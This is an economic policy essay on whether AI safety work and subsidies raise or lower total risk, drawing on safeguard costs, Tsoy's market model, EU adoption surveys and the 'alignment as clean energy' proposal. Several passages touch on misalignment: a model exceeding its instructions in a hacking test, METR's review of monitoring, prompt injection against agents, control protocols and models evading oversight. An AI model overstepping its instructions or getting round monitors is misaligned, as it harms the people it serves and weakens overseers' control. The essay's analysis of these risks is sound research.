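Not all other safeguards have come to block fewer harmless requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with requests about biology. Astra refused 82.9 percent of those it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for Sol, but it also blocked 4.7 percent of the harmless ones, up from 1 percent. These were test questions, so the figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's rate for ordinary traffic, but they show that stricter safeguards can still block some useful answers.

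Developers have also added new kinds of monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's own models for unauthorised behaviour takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. Anthropic's first misuse classifiers, a different safeguard, required about as much extra computing. OpenAI now runs a similar monitoring system whenever Astra uses tools for customers, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

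Some safety costs don't depend on how much people use the model. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI spent an estimated 200,000 hours of computing, measured on a standard AI chip, on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks. At around $2 an hour, that would cost about $400,000. This is only a partial count, but OpenAI could easily afford many times as much, so a subsidy for this kind of testing would probably not change whether it releases a model. Shortages of time and expertise are more likely to delay a release, and public money could relieve them only by training researchers or paying for shared methods.

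### When an earlier release adds risk

The break-even rule needs a small change when a safeguard may decide whether a model comes out. Let *a* be the chance that the developer would have released the model anyway. The expected harm from release is then *a* × Q₀h₀ without the safeguard and Q₁h₁ with it. If a released model would get the same amount of use either way, the safeguard lowers expected harm as long as

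h₁/h₀ < *a*.

A safeguard that cuts risk per use by 90 percent passes this test if the developer had more than a 10 percent chance of releasing the model without it, while one that cuts risk by 30 percent passes only if that chance was above 70 percent. The most worrying case is therefore a weak safeguard that leads a developer to release a model it would otherwise have been unlikely to release.

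A developer that doesn't release a model now usually releases it later. Suppose a successor will replace a model a year from now, and a safeguard lets the developer start selling the model today instead of in a month. The model will be in use for 12 months rather than 11, which is about 9 percent more use. Cutting the risk per use by a little over 8 percent offsets this. If Astra's safeguards let OpenAI avoid a similar delay, they almost certainly reduced the total harm from the model's use.

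This calculation leaves out the damage a model can do before release, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in during an internal test. Delaying release therefore doesn't eliminate the harm. The calculation also leaves out that earlier revenue may raise F by bringing the next model forward. A month's delay might matter more for the next model's timing than for everyday use.

### Low risk because of limited ability

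All of these cases assume that safety work makes a model safe enough to release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has cast doubt on that assumption for the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe on its own.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that this risk was low for the models the company had in July. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout their behaviour without the company having detected it. It also expects its monitoring and security to prevent much of the harm that milder misalignment could cause.

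Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

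The UK AI Security Institute test that Christiano cited somewhat supports their view of alignment training. Anthropic reports that the model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 attempts at a hacking exercise. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the test provides little evidence of how well those safeguards work. It does suggest that training was not the only thing keeping the risk low.

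If METR is right, Anthropic could have justified releasing the same models with much less work on misalignment, because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The work would then have done little to enable their release, contrary to the complement argument, and little to reduce catastrophic risk at the time, which was already low. A subsidy for it in 2026 would have had little effect on either the models' release or the risk, apart from whatever researchers learnt for later models.

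METR's conclusion does not extend to misuse. A model may be too weak to take over a company's computers yet quite able to explain a dangerous experiment, and the classifiers on Opus 4 are meant to stop people who want help with weapons. The conclusion also does not apply to Astra's hacking abilities, which were very strong in tests. OpenAI relied on its safeguards to justify releasing Astra.

A company decides whether a release is justified based on what it believes about its safeguards. Managers who think the safeguards work may approve a model they would otherwise have held back, even if they are wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, highlights Anthropic's admission that its classifiers had a gap that the company did not notice for 11 months. During those months, Anthropic relied on a safeguard that was weaker than it thought.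 Such a safeguard can lead to the full increase in use while providing only part of the expected reduction in risk.

The inability argument is also getting harder to make. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations. Less than a year and a half later, it rated Astra Critical. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. As models pass more thresholds, more releases will depend on safeguards, so the record up to 2026 probably understates how much safety work will affect future releases.

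### Telling the two kinds of safeguard apart

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a safeguard made a release possible or was added to a release that would have happened anyway. In both cases, the company announces a powerful model together with new protections. The safeguard made the release possible only if the company would have held the model back had the protections failed their tests.

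If a company postpones a finished model because a safeguard isn't ready, and releases it soon after the safeguard passes, the safeguard probably affected the decision to release. Astra comes closest to this pattern, but the Hugging Face break-in had already slowed OpenAI's research, so not all of the delay came from Astra's rating. It would help to know the release date planned before the first warning.

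Companies would provide better evidence if, before testing a safeguard, they recorded the result they need and what they will do if the model falls short. OpenAI wrote an internal report on Astra's safeguards to inform its decision, but the public has only a summary. A list of models that companies delayed or cancelled would be just as useful, because announcements mostly describe releases that went ahead.

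Failures after release would be even better evidence of whether a safeguard is a condition of sale. If a company finds that a classifier has stopped working but keeps selling the model instead of withdrawing it until the classifier is fixed, the safeguard was closer to an optional extra. Anthropic's 11-month gap can't show how the company treated its safeguard, since it didn't know about the gap, but its response in the days after it found out could.

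The thresholds also need watching. Anthropic updated two of them between its first and second risk reports, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Companies can have good reasons to change thresholds as they learn more about which abilities are dangerous. But if a company raises a threshold just before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one, the safeguards attached to that threshold did little to constrain the release. Customers' demands and pressure from competitors can also speed up or delay a release, so a government that pays for safeguards would learn more if it also asked for release plans, test results and threshold changes.

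## What companies that buy AI will pay for safety

After deciding to release a model, a developer has to sell it, mostly to companies that build it into their own products. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose the customer or pay a fine. The agency therefore has a selfish reason to want a safer model, because a model that causes fewer accidents is cheaper to use.

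*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) builds an economic model of a market in which a single AI developer, the provider, rents a language model to several companies that compete for the same customers. Tsoy assumes that everyone cares only about profit and works out how much safety they still buy.

### How a safer model sells more

Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and trains its model on it.
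2. Each company negotiates a fee for using the model.
3. Each company can train its copy further on data of its own.
4. The companies decide how much to produce, and prices settle where customers buy all of it.

For a company that uses the model, one unit of output costs

c = a + b/n^β

plus w, the cost of running the model. Here n is the amount of safety data behind the company's copy. It includes the provider's data, which count for less because they fit the company's work less closely. The cost of accidents that more data could prevent is b when n is 1, and β sets how fast it falls. Everything else is in a, including accidents that no amount of data would prevent. Tsoy takes the shape of the formula from scaling laws, the finding that AI models' errors tend to fall as a power of the amount of training data.

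If the companies all have the same costs, each one sells

q = (1 − c − w) / (2 + γ(m − 1))

units per potential customer. There are m companies, γ measures how similar their products are (from 0 to 1), and the highest price that anyone would pay is set at 1.

Suppose two travel agencies have 10,000 potential customers, the top price is $100 and γ is 0.5. Each booking costs an agency $35 in ordinary expenses, $5 to run the model and $10 in preventable accidents, for a total of $50. Each agency then sells 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 bookings per potential customer, or 2,000 in total, at $70 each. If β is 0.5, four times as much safety data halves the cost of preventable accidents to $5 per booking. The total cost per booking falls to $45, and each agency sells 2,200 bookings at $67 each.

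Every booking uses the same amount of AI, so use of the model rises by 10 percent. That makes safety data a complement to AI in the price sense. Preventable accidents still fall by 45 percent in total, because the number per booking halves while bookings rise by only 10 percent.

The same formulas can give the opposite result when a product is so dangerous that it hardly sells. If preventable accidents cost $50 a booking, each agency would sell only 400 bookings. Reducing that cost to $35 would raise each agency's sales to 1,000 bookings and its total accident bill from $20,000 to $35,000. Further safety improvements would reduce the total only once the cost fell below $30 a booking. Tsoy's results on safety spending assume that preventable accidents cost little compared with what customers will pay, so they apply to products that already sell well.

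The growth in use also depends on how the provider charges. The example assumes a subscription, in which each agency pays the running cost plus a fee that doesn't change with sales. If the provider charges by the amount of text processed, its fee becomes part of the cost of each booking. A provider with half the bargaining power would then take about half of the $5 saving, and use would rise by only about half as much.

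### Who spends too much and who too little

If only one of the two agencies gets the extra safety data, its profit rises from $40,000 to about $51,400 before the cost of the data, while its rival loses $2,600 as customers switch. Because this gain is larger than the two agencies' combined gain, the agency will spend more on safety than the two would choose if they acted together.

Under Tsoy's formulas, each agency uses 4 units of data when a unit costs $1,600. That is more than the 3.3 units that would maximise the industry's profit, but less than the 4.8 that would be best counting customers' gains from lower prices as well. With eight or more agencies, competition would push their spending above the best amount even by this broader measure. Each agency would still buy less safety data than in a market of two, because more competitors leave it with less profit.

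The provider's training makes the model safer for every agency, but the provider gets only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose better training would be worth $10,000 to each of two agencies and would cost the provider $12,000. The training is worth doing because the agencies would gain $20,000 in total, but if the provider expects to receive only half of that, it won't do the training. The agencies would pay more as a group, but each negotiates separately, and only after the provider has decided how much to train.

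Making the provider legally responsible for accidents doesn't necessarily help. If the law merely moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it, and nobody's safety spending changes.

### Fines and subsidies

A company that does its own safety training chooses

n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of a unit of data and A is the profit the company loses when its cost per unit rises by $1. Only the ratio of b to λ matters here. A fine that doubles what preventable accidents cost the company therefore has the same effect on safety as a subsidy that halves the price of data. Either one raises the amount of data by 59 percent in the example and reduces preventable accidents per booking by 21 percent.

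The two policies have different effects on use:

| Policy | Preventable accidents per booking | Bookings per agency | Total preventable accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2,200 | 100 |
| Subsidy that halves the price of data | 79 | 2,241 | 81 |
| Fine that doubles the cost of accidents | 79 | 2,083 | 75 |

(Accidents are relative to 100 with no policy.)

The subsidy still works well because the extra use is tiny compared with the gain in safety. The fine prevents more accidents than the subsidy because it also makes AI more expensive to use. Tsoy warns that fines and safety standards reduce profits and may slow adoption, and that a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise safety and profits, but taxpayers pay for them.

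Who gets the subsidy also matters. Each agency in the example wants 4 units of data. The provider supplies the equivalent of 1, so each agency buys 3. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply the equivalent of 2, each agency buys only 2, which saves the agencies money but makes the model no safer. A subsidy to the provider improves safety only once the provider supplies so much that the agencies have stopped buying their own data. Until then, a government should subsidize the agencies.

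An auditor could easily miss this form of low additionality. The provider does collect data that it would not have collected otherwise, but the agencies cancel the benefit by doing less.

### Harm that buyers do not pay for

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as safety data accumulate. A travel agency has no commercial reason to pay for a model that refuses to help design a virus, because it would not count the damage from an epidemic as a cost of selling bookings. Even a market that handled chatbot errors perfectly could therefore provide far too little protection against a catastrophe.

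An appendix to Tsoy's paper also counts everyday harm to customers that companies don't compensate. Counting this harm doesn't always justify more spending on safety. Training prevents some of it, but also increases sales, which adds to the harm that training can't prevent. Suppose each booking causes $10 of unpreventable harm and $1 of preventable harm, so 2,000 bookings cause $22,000 of harm. If training halves the preventable harm and raises sales to 2,200 bookings, the total is $23,100. Total harm to customers rises even though the agency's own accident costs halve, but customers also pay $3 less for each booking.

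### Why companies say they do not use AI

If safety worries keep many companies from using AI, safety tools could increase use by much more than in the travel example. *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), from the EU's statistics office, Eurostat, reports that 20 percent of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 8.1 percent in 2023. Eurostat also asked companies that had considered AI but weren't using it why they weren't. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* (AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce) reports that about 70 percent said they lacked expertise, 54 percent were unsure of the legal consequences, and 53 percent worried about breaching data protection and privacy. Only 18 percent thought AI would not be useful to them. According to AI World, 38 percent cited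 high costs, so companies named legal and privacy worries more often than price.

Those percentages make safety look more decisive than it is, because the companies that had considered AI but weren't using it made up only 11.1 percent of all companies. Roughly 69 percent had neither used AI nor considered it. Companies could also give more than one reason, and 70 percent of the group that had considered AI lacked expertise. So at most 30 percent of that group, or about 3.3 percent of all companies, can have had privacy worries without also lacking expertise. If a privacy tool persuaded all of them to adopt AI, the number of companies using AI would rise by about 17 percent. Total risk would still fall if the tool reduced risk per use by more than 14 percent and the new users resembled the old ones.

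Large companies seem more cautious. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that 9.3 percent of all EU companies with at least 250 employees named privacy as a reason for not using AI, and 5.5 percent named cost. Since 55 percent of large companies already used AI, about a fifth of those that didn't named privacy as a reason.

The answers don't correspond exactly to problems that safety technology could solve. A company unsure of the legal consequences may fear being sued over a chatbot's mistake, which a more reliable model would make less likely, or it may not know what the law allows. Germany's official version of the survey, Destatis' *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment size class* (2025), lists eight reasons. Neither unreliable output nor the risk of being hacked is among them, so the figures don't show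 how often either one deters companies.

Safety is less prominent in surveys elsewhere. In the UK government's 2025 survey, the main barriers to adoption were that companies saw no need for AI or lacked the skills to use it. According to Technopolis Group, the companies also often mentioned ethical concerns, high costs and unclear regulation.

An American survey did come close to covering unreliability. According to Manchester Ink Link's *NH businesses lag when it comes to AI use*, nearly 86 percent of New Hampshire businesses with no plans to use AI in 2024 said it wasn't applicable to them, 5.7 percent called the technology too immature, 5 percent mentioned privacy or security, and 2.5 percent said it cost too much. Those answers are from one small state when only 3.5 percent of its businesses used AI. By the winter of 2025–26 the national figure was 17 to 20 percent, according to the U.S.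 Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Many businesses that once thought AI irrelevant may since have found a use for it and run into other obstacles.

### What companies let agents do

Asking companies why they don't use AI misses those that already use it but limit what it may do. A travel agency might let a chatbot answer questions but not issue refunds. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, safety technology may affect use mostly by changing such limits.

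One danger specific to agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. An agent that follows them might send money or private files to the attacker. Companies can install filters that look for such instructions, restrict the files and tools an agent can reach, run it on an isolated computer, or require an employee to approve risky actions. They have good reason to pay for these defences because they would bear much of the loss themselves.

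They may then use the added protection to give the agent more freedom. Suppose an agency lets its agent issue refunds of up to $50, and a new filter stops 80 percent of the attacks that used to succeed. If the agency responds by raising the limit to $500, and attackers always take the maximum, its expected loss doubles:

0.2 × 10 = 2

The agency might still be right to do this if faster refunds save it more than it loses. But an AI agent with access to customers' passport details also puts other people at risk, and the agency has less reason to consider their losses.

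A new defence can also replace an old one. If an employee who checks the agent's actions catches 80 percent of the harmful ones, and a filter independently catches 70 percent, together they catch 94 percent. But checking takes staff time, so the company may decide that the filter is good enough and stop the checks. The company then catches 70 percent of harmful actions, down from 80 percent before it bought the filter, even though the filter works as advertised.

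To find out how common this is, researchers would need records of what companies let their agents do before and after installing a defence, and the same records from similar companies that did not install it. Without that comparison, they could easily credit the defence when companies had actually given their agents more freedom because the underlying models had improved.

### American companies and Chinese models

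The clearest sign that buyers often care more about other things than safety comes from a congressional investigation published in November 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that American companies were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. The committees' Republican chairmen warn that companies can build a model into other products without disclosing its origin, and that anyone can strip the safeguards from one very capable Chinese model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

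The investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. At Airbnb, customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and its assistant, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers anything.

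This is good evidence that a low price can outweigh a government's security concerns, but it doesn't show that the companies ignored safety. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, which the committees say substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. A leak of customer data would hurt Airbnb, but most of the other dangers in the report, such as national dependence on Chinese technology or criminals' use of the same models, would mainly hurt other people. The companies' choices therefore fit Tsoy's assumption that buyers pay to avoid their own losses.

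Three companies also can't represent American business as a whole, particularly as the committees were looking for users of Chinese models and had little reason to feature companies that rejected them over security. The chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models, so they had reason to stress how attractive the Chinese ones are.

If buyers are this sensitive to price, safety rules that make American models more expensive could push some use towards models with weaker protections. For example, if an open-weight model caused three times as much harm per use as a closed one, a rule that made the closed model 20 percent safer would increase total harm once the added cost drove more than about 9 percent of its users to the open model. A subsidy for the same improvement avoids this problem because it doesn't raise the price.

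A subsidy to the provider would not reach companies that have already switched to an open-weight model. In Tsoy's model, a company that switches loses the benefit of the provider's shared safety training. If it was already doing some safety training of its own, it does more to make up the difference, and its AI stays as safe as before. If it relied entirely on the provider, its AI generally becomes less safe. Subsidising the safety data and testing that companies buy for their own products would help them whichever model they use.

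## The proposal to subsidise alignment like clean energy

Solar subsidies worked so well that buyers eventually needed them much less, and some alignment researchers want governments to subsidise alignment in the same way. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, an essay from early 2025, argues that public money could make aligned AI the better product, so that companies would choose it for profit. The essay comes from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research and could apply for the kind of grants the essay recommends.

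The essay was aimed at officials in Washington, many of whom associated AI safety with red tape and lost market share. It argues that alignment often improves performance, and its main example is RLHF, which nearly all leading developers use because they need it to compete. Where alignment does add costs, the essay argues that early investment will bring them down, as happened with solar panels. These cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30, a drop the essay attributes to research, public policy and growing scale. It also cites Georgetown, Texas, a conservative city that switched to renewable power in 2015 because wind and solar offered lower and steadier costs.

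Governments could therefore offer computing credits, grants or preferential contracts to companies that adopt the best alignment methods or publish evidence of testing new ones. Companies that did neither would face no penalty. The essay also recommends funding unorthodox research that other funders neglect, reserving a share of computing on federal land for alignment, and running AI agents that do alignment research, even if only about 1 percent of their output is useful.

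Some safety costs have fallen much as the essay predicts. Anthropic's misuse classifiers, for example, became much cheaper to run, though without any subsidy. But unlike a solar panel, which does the same job however large the world's power stations become, an alignment method has to keep working on more capable models. The essay concedes in a footnote that its methods are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligence.

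### What the technical examples show

The essay lists ten technical papers as evidence that alignment can improve performance. They do show better performance, but several have little to do with safety.

Aligner (Ji et al., 2024) is one of the better examples. It is a small model that learns the difference between worse and better answers, then corrects another model's answers without retraining that model. According to the essay, it made answers more helpful, more honest and less harmful. A model can become less harmful without learning anything new, so this looks like a gain in safety as well as in what customers pay for.

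Critique fine-tuning improves a model's mathematical reasoning by training it to explain what is wrong with incorrect solutions instead of copying correct ones. With about 50,000 examples and an hour of training, it matched competitors that needed 140 times as much compute. That is an impressive gain in capability, but the result doesn't show that the model became safer. A subsidy for this work would therefore pay for more efficient training in mathematics.

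The example most like solar power is a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues on reducing the alignment tax. RLHF can make a model forget some of what it knew. Lin and colleagues averaged the model's weights from before and after RLHF, which kept more of the old abilities for a given amount of alignment. The method doesn't make a model safer by itself, but a developer that had been skimping on alignment might do more of it when doing so sacrifices fewer abilities. The result also shows that the tax was still positive, since the method reduced it.

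Four of the ten papers, including the one on critique fine-tuning, measure success mainly by accuracy in mathematics, common-sense reasoning or planning. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had complained the year before, in *Safetywashing*, that "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is better at a task than its supervisors, was increasingly used as a name for work that improves performance in mathematics.

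### When aligned AI replaces unaligned AI

A power grid that uses more solar power can burn less coal. But aligned and unaligned models are both frontier AI, so a subsidy for alignment can move customers from unaligned models to aligned ones while the total amount of frontier AI stays the same or grows. Aligned AI is a substitute for unaligned AI of the same kind, but a complement to frontier AI as a whole.

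Moving customers to better-aligned models can still be worthwhile. Suppose half of all use involves well-aligned models that cause $1 of harm per use, and the other half involves poorly aligned ones that cause $2, for an average of $1.50. If a subsidy raises the well-aligned share to 80 percent, the average falls to $1.20, and use can grow by 25 percent before total harm exceeds its original level.

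This kind of displacement matters most where customers can choose between safer and riskier models, and where each use adds a little harm. Open-weight models are a good example. Many of the American companies that now use Chinese models might switch to an equally cheap one whose safeguards were harder to remove.

An alignment subsidy does much less good if a single badly aligned system could cause a catastrophe. Jensen and colleagues multiply together each developer's chance of avoiding disaster. With five developers at 90 percent each, the chance of disaster is 41 percent. If a subsidy persuades four of them to adopt a method that raises their own figure to 99 percent, the chance of disaster falls to about 14 percent. That is a big improvement, but most of the remaining risk comes from the developer that didn't adopt the method. If it had, the chance would be about 5 percent. One careless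 developer might therefore undo much of what the others achieved, unlike the last coal plant on a clean grid, which adds only its own pollution. A subsidy with no penalty for refusing it is badly suited to reaching such a developer.

### Safety teams inside AI companies

A less flattering comparison with energy has circulated among AI safety researchers since 2022. It likens AI to an energy industry in which oil company staff and environmental campaigners see themselves as one profession, go to the same parties and move between jobs on both sides. The comparison is somewhat accurate, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have some of the best-known safety teams, and people who worried about AI risk helped to found all three companies.

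Safety researchers have good reasons to cooperate with AI companies. The companies pay for their work and let them study the newest models. A hostile campaign would do the most damage to the companies that listen to safety researchers, and might let less careful developers in the United States or China take the lead. But these reasons don't settle whether a government should subsidise the companies.

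The comparison also shows a weakness in the solar analogy. Solar manufacturers gained when coal lost customers, so a solar subsidy built up an industry with an interest in replacing coal. An alignment subsidy paid to a frontier developer strengthens a company that earns its money from frontier models. In that respect, it is more like the carbon capture credit, which leaves the owners of fossil-fuel plants richer and with more to protect. Grants to universities and nonprofits avoid some of this problem, although AI companies can still use the published research.

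Others worry that safety research could do harm by solving the easy problems and leaving the hard one. Few people would buy a household robot that often injured people. Research that prevented those injuries would let companies sell the robot, and years of safe use would reassure its owners. But this wouldn't show whether a much more capable robot would obey them.

A developer also has a reason to accept more risk than the public would, since other people would bear most of the losses in a catastrophe. Suppose a company will release any system that it thinks has less than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and safety work reduces the chance from 10 percent to 4 percent. If the company would certainly have held back the riskier version, the work has raised the risk from zero to 4 percent. Whether the work raises or lowers the risk depends on how likely the company was to release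 the riskier version anyway.

How much this matters depends on how hard alignment is. The worst case is that alignment is very hard, company leaders don't realise it, and failures appear only once models pass some level of ability. In that case, partial solutions bring the dangerous release forward and do little to make it safer. If risk instead falls a little with every improvement, partial solutions are worth having. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Stopping a research programme is easier than restarting one, which is some reason to keep funding the work in the meantime.

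The essay accepts part of the objection in its footnotes, which say that more capable models may have more ways to get round human oversight. One commenter argued that the proposal assumes nobody will soon build an unaligned superintelligence with current methods. Someone defending the essay replied that they hoped there was enough time, and that they preferred a world in which alignment advances more than it otherwise would. The critic would have agreed if alignment work did not affect when superintelligence arrives, but thought that it did. Many of the ten examples make models more capable, so the critic is probably right that alignment work brings superintelligence sooner. The size of the effect is much less clear, as the dispute over ChatGPT showed.

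### Research that companies already pay for

If alignment is as profitable as the essay says, companies will do much of it without subsidies. The best evidence on what they do without them is now two years old. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted these into 11 areas and asked whether each area would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its models more useful.

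| Research area | Papers | Companies' reasons to fund it |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Strong: models become more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability, or understanding a model's inner workings | 19 | Fairly strong: attracts talent and helps with model design |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Strong: opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong: regulators increasingly want them |
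| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Weak for now, and limits could make agents less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | Strong if the methods work: answers become more reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 | Weak: the benefits are distant and uncertain |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Moderate: helps with privacy law and avoids scandals |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Weak: could bring bad publicity, regulation or lawsuits |
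| Safety of many interacting AI systems | 0 | Mixed: useful, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Moderate: could allow wider deployment |

The four largest areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Seven of the essay's ten examples train models on some form of feedback, preference or criticism, and a subsidy for better human feedback would mostly pay companies for work they were already doing. The essay therefore makes a weak case that computing credits would lead to additional work. Its separate call to fund neglected research is much stronger.

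Delaney and colleagues identified three areas that seemed likely to stay neglected: safety by design, interacting AI systems, and model organisms. A model organism is a fairly simple AI system that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to learn how the trait develops and whether safety training removes it. Research on model organisms could avoid the complement problem better than other kinds, because it makes no product easier to sell and any evidence of danger it finds may lead regulators or customers to slow down.

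The count leaves out unpublished research, and companies have reasons to keep secret their profitable methods and their defences against attackers. It missed some relevant DeepMind work on interacting AI systems, partly because the titles lacked the right keywords. It also doesn't measure how much money or computing power each area received.

The list of neglected areas can also go out of date quickly. Control research aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, for example by having a weaker, trusted model check its code. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it, but they expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. By 2026 OpenAI was using a good deal of computing to monitor its own models. Public money would probably have added much more to control research in 2023 than in 2026, so a funder has to keep reviewing its list.

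### Capability research sold as safety

A government can subsidise solar power by paying for each metered kilowatt-hour, but there is no comparable way to measure alignment. One commenter on the essay worried that AI companies would claim the subsidies by presenting capability work as safety work, and asked whether a government could tell the difference.

Developers usually measure safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Ren and colleagues asked whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the most capable ones. They tested a few dozen language models from 2024 or earlier on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the benchmarks to best capture the differences between models. For the 26 models trained for chat, this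 score explained about 71 percent of the variation in their results on the 12 benchmarks.

For each safety benchmark, they then measured the correlation between two rankings of the same models, one by capability and one by safety. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
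|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in oversight research | 0.78 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
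| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and the first four safety benchmarks in the table were correlated with capability about as strongly. Ren and colleagues judged that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem, which means a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. On the last four benchmarks in the table, more capable models were no safer, or were less safe.

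The choice of formula can determine whether a calibration measure also rewards accuracy. Suppose one model is 60 percent confident in its answers and gets 60 percent of them right, while another is 90 percent confident and gets 90 percent right. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy, so both have a calibration error of zero. A common measure called the Brier score adds a second term, p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. The first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, and lower is better. The second model scores better only because it is more accurate. In the study, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy for chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

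A property that correlates highly with capabilities can still be valuable, since people are better off with a chatbot that repeats fewer myths. But if bigger models acquire the property anyway, public money for it adds little, so the labelling and additionality problems often occur together. Ren and colleagues list grant applications as one cause of mislabelling, since researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when funders want safety.

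Those correlations describe the models of 2024, and later studies suggest that the relationship is less consistent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four safety tests for AI agents, run on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. On a test of spotting unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, overall accuracy rose with general knowledge (a correlation of 0.71), but the ability to recognise harmless records as harmless hardly did (0.16). The test's official score was more seriously flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

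Wang and colleagues also show that such correlations can easily mislead. They found an apparently strong trade-off between two kinds of safety across seven models (−0.64), but it disappeared when they tested 18 (0.02). The small model Llama 3.1 8B came top on a test of refusing to carry out harmful tasks and close to bottom on resisting hidden instructions from attackers. The first test's score counts how much of each task a model completes, so Llama may have done well partly because it couldn't finish the harmful tasks. A subsidy tied to that test could therefore reward developers whose models are less capable rather than safer.

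*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that safety tests with the same label often rank models quite differently. One popular bias test, scored by accuracy, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had warned about a version of this test two years earlier, yet it is often the only bias test companies report for new models.

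A government should be wary of giving companies credits for high safety scores, because a developer could earn them by training a larger model. It could instead pay for the improvement a method makes to one fixed model. But a method like critique fine-tuning improves a fixed model's mathematics, so the government would have to test for capability gains as well. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the safety test measures anything that matters.

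### Britain's Alignment Project

Britain already has a public fund for alignment research, the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million, a week after the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The total had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The backers include governments, charities and several AI companies, among them OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million.

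The government openly wants wider use of AI as well as safer AI. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and said that alignment research tackles it directly. In the launch announcement, the government had also promised that alignment would help keep Britain competitive (UK government, 2025). On this view, the complement effect is a benefit. That is reasonable for everyday uses of AI but harder to defend for catastrophic risks, where use might grow faster than alignment research advances.

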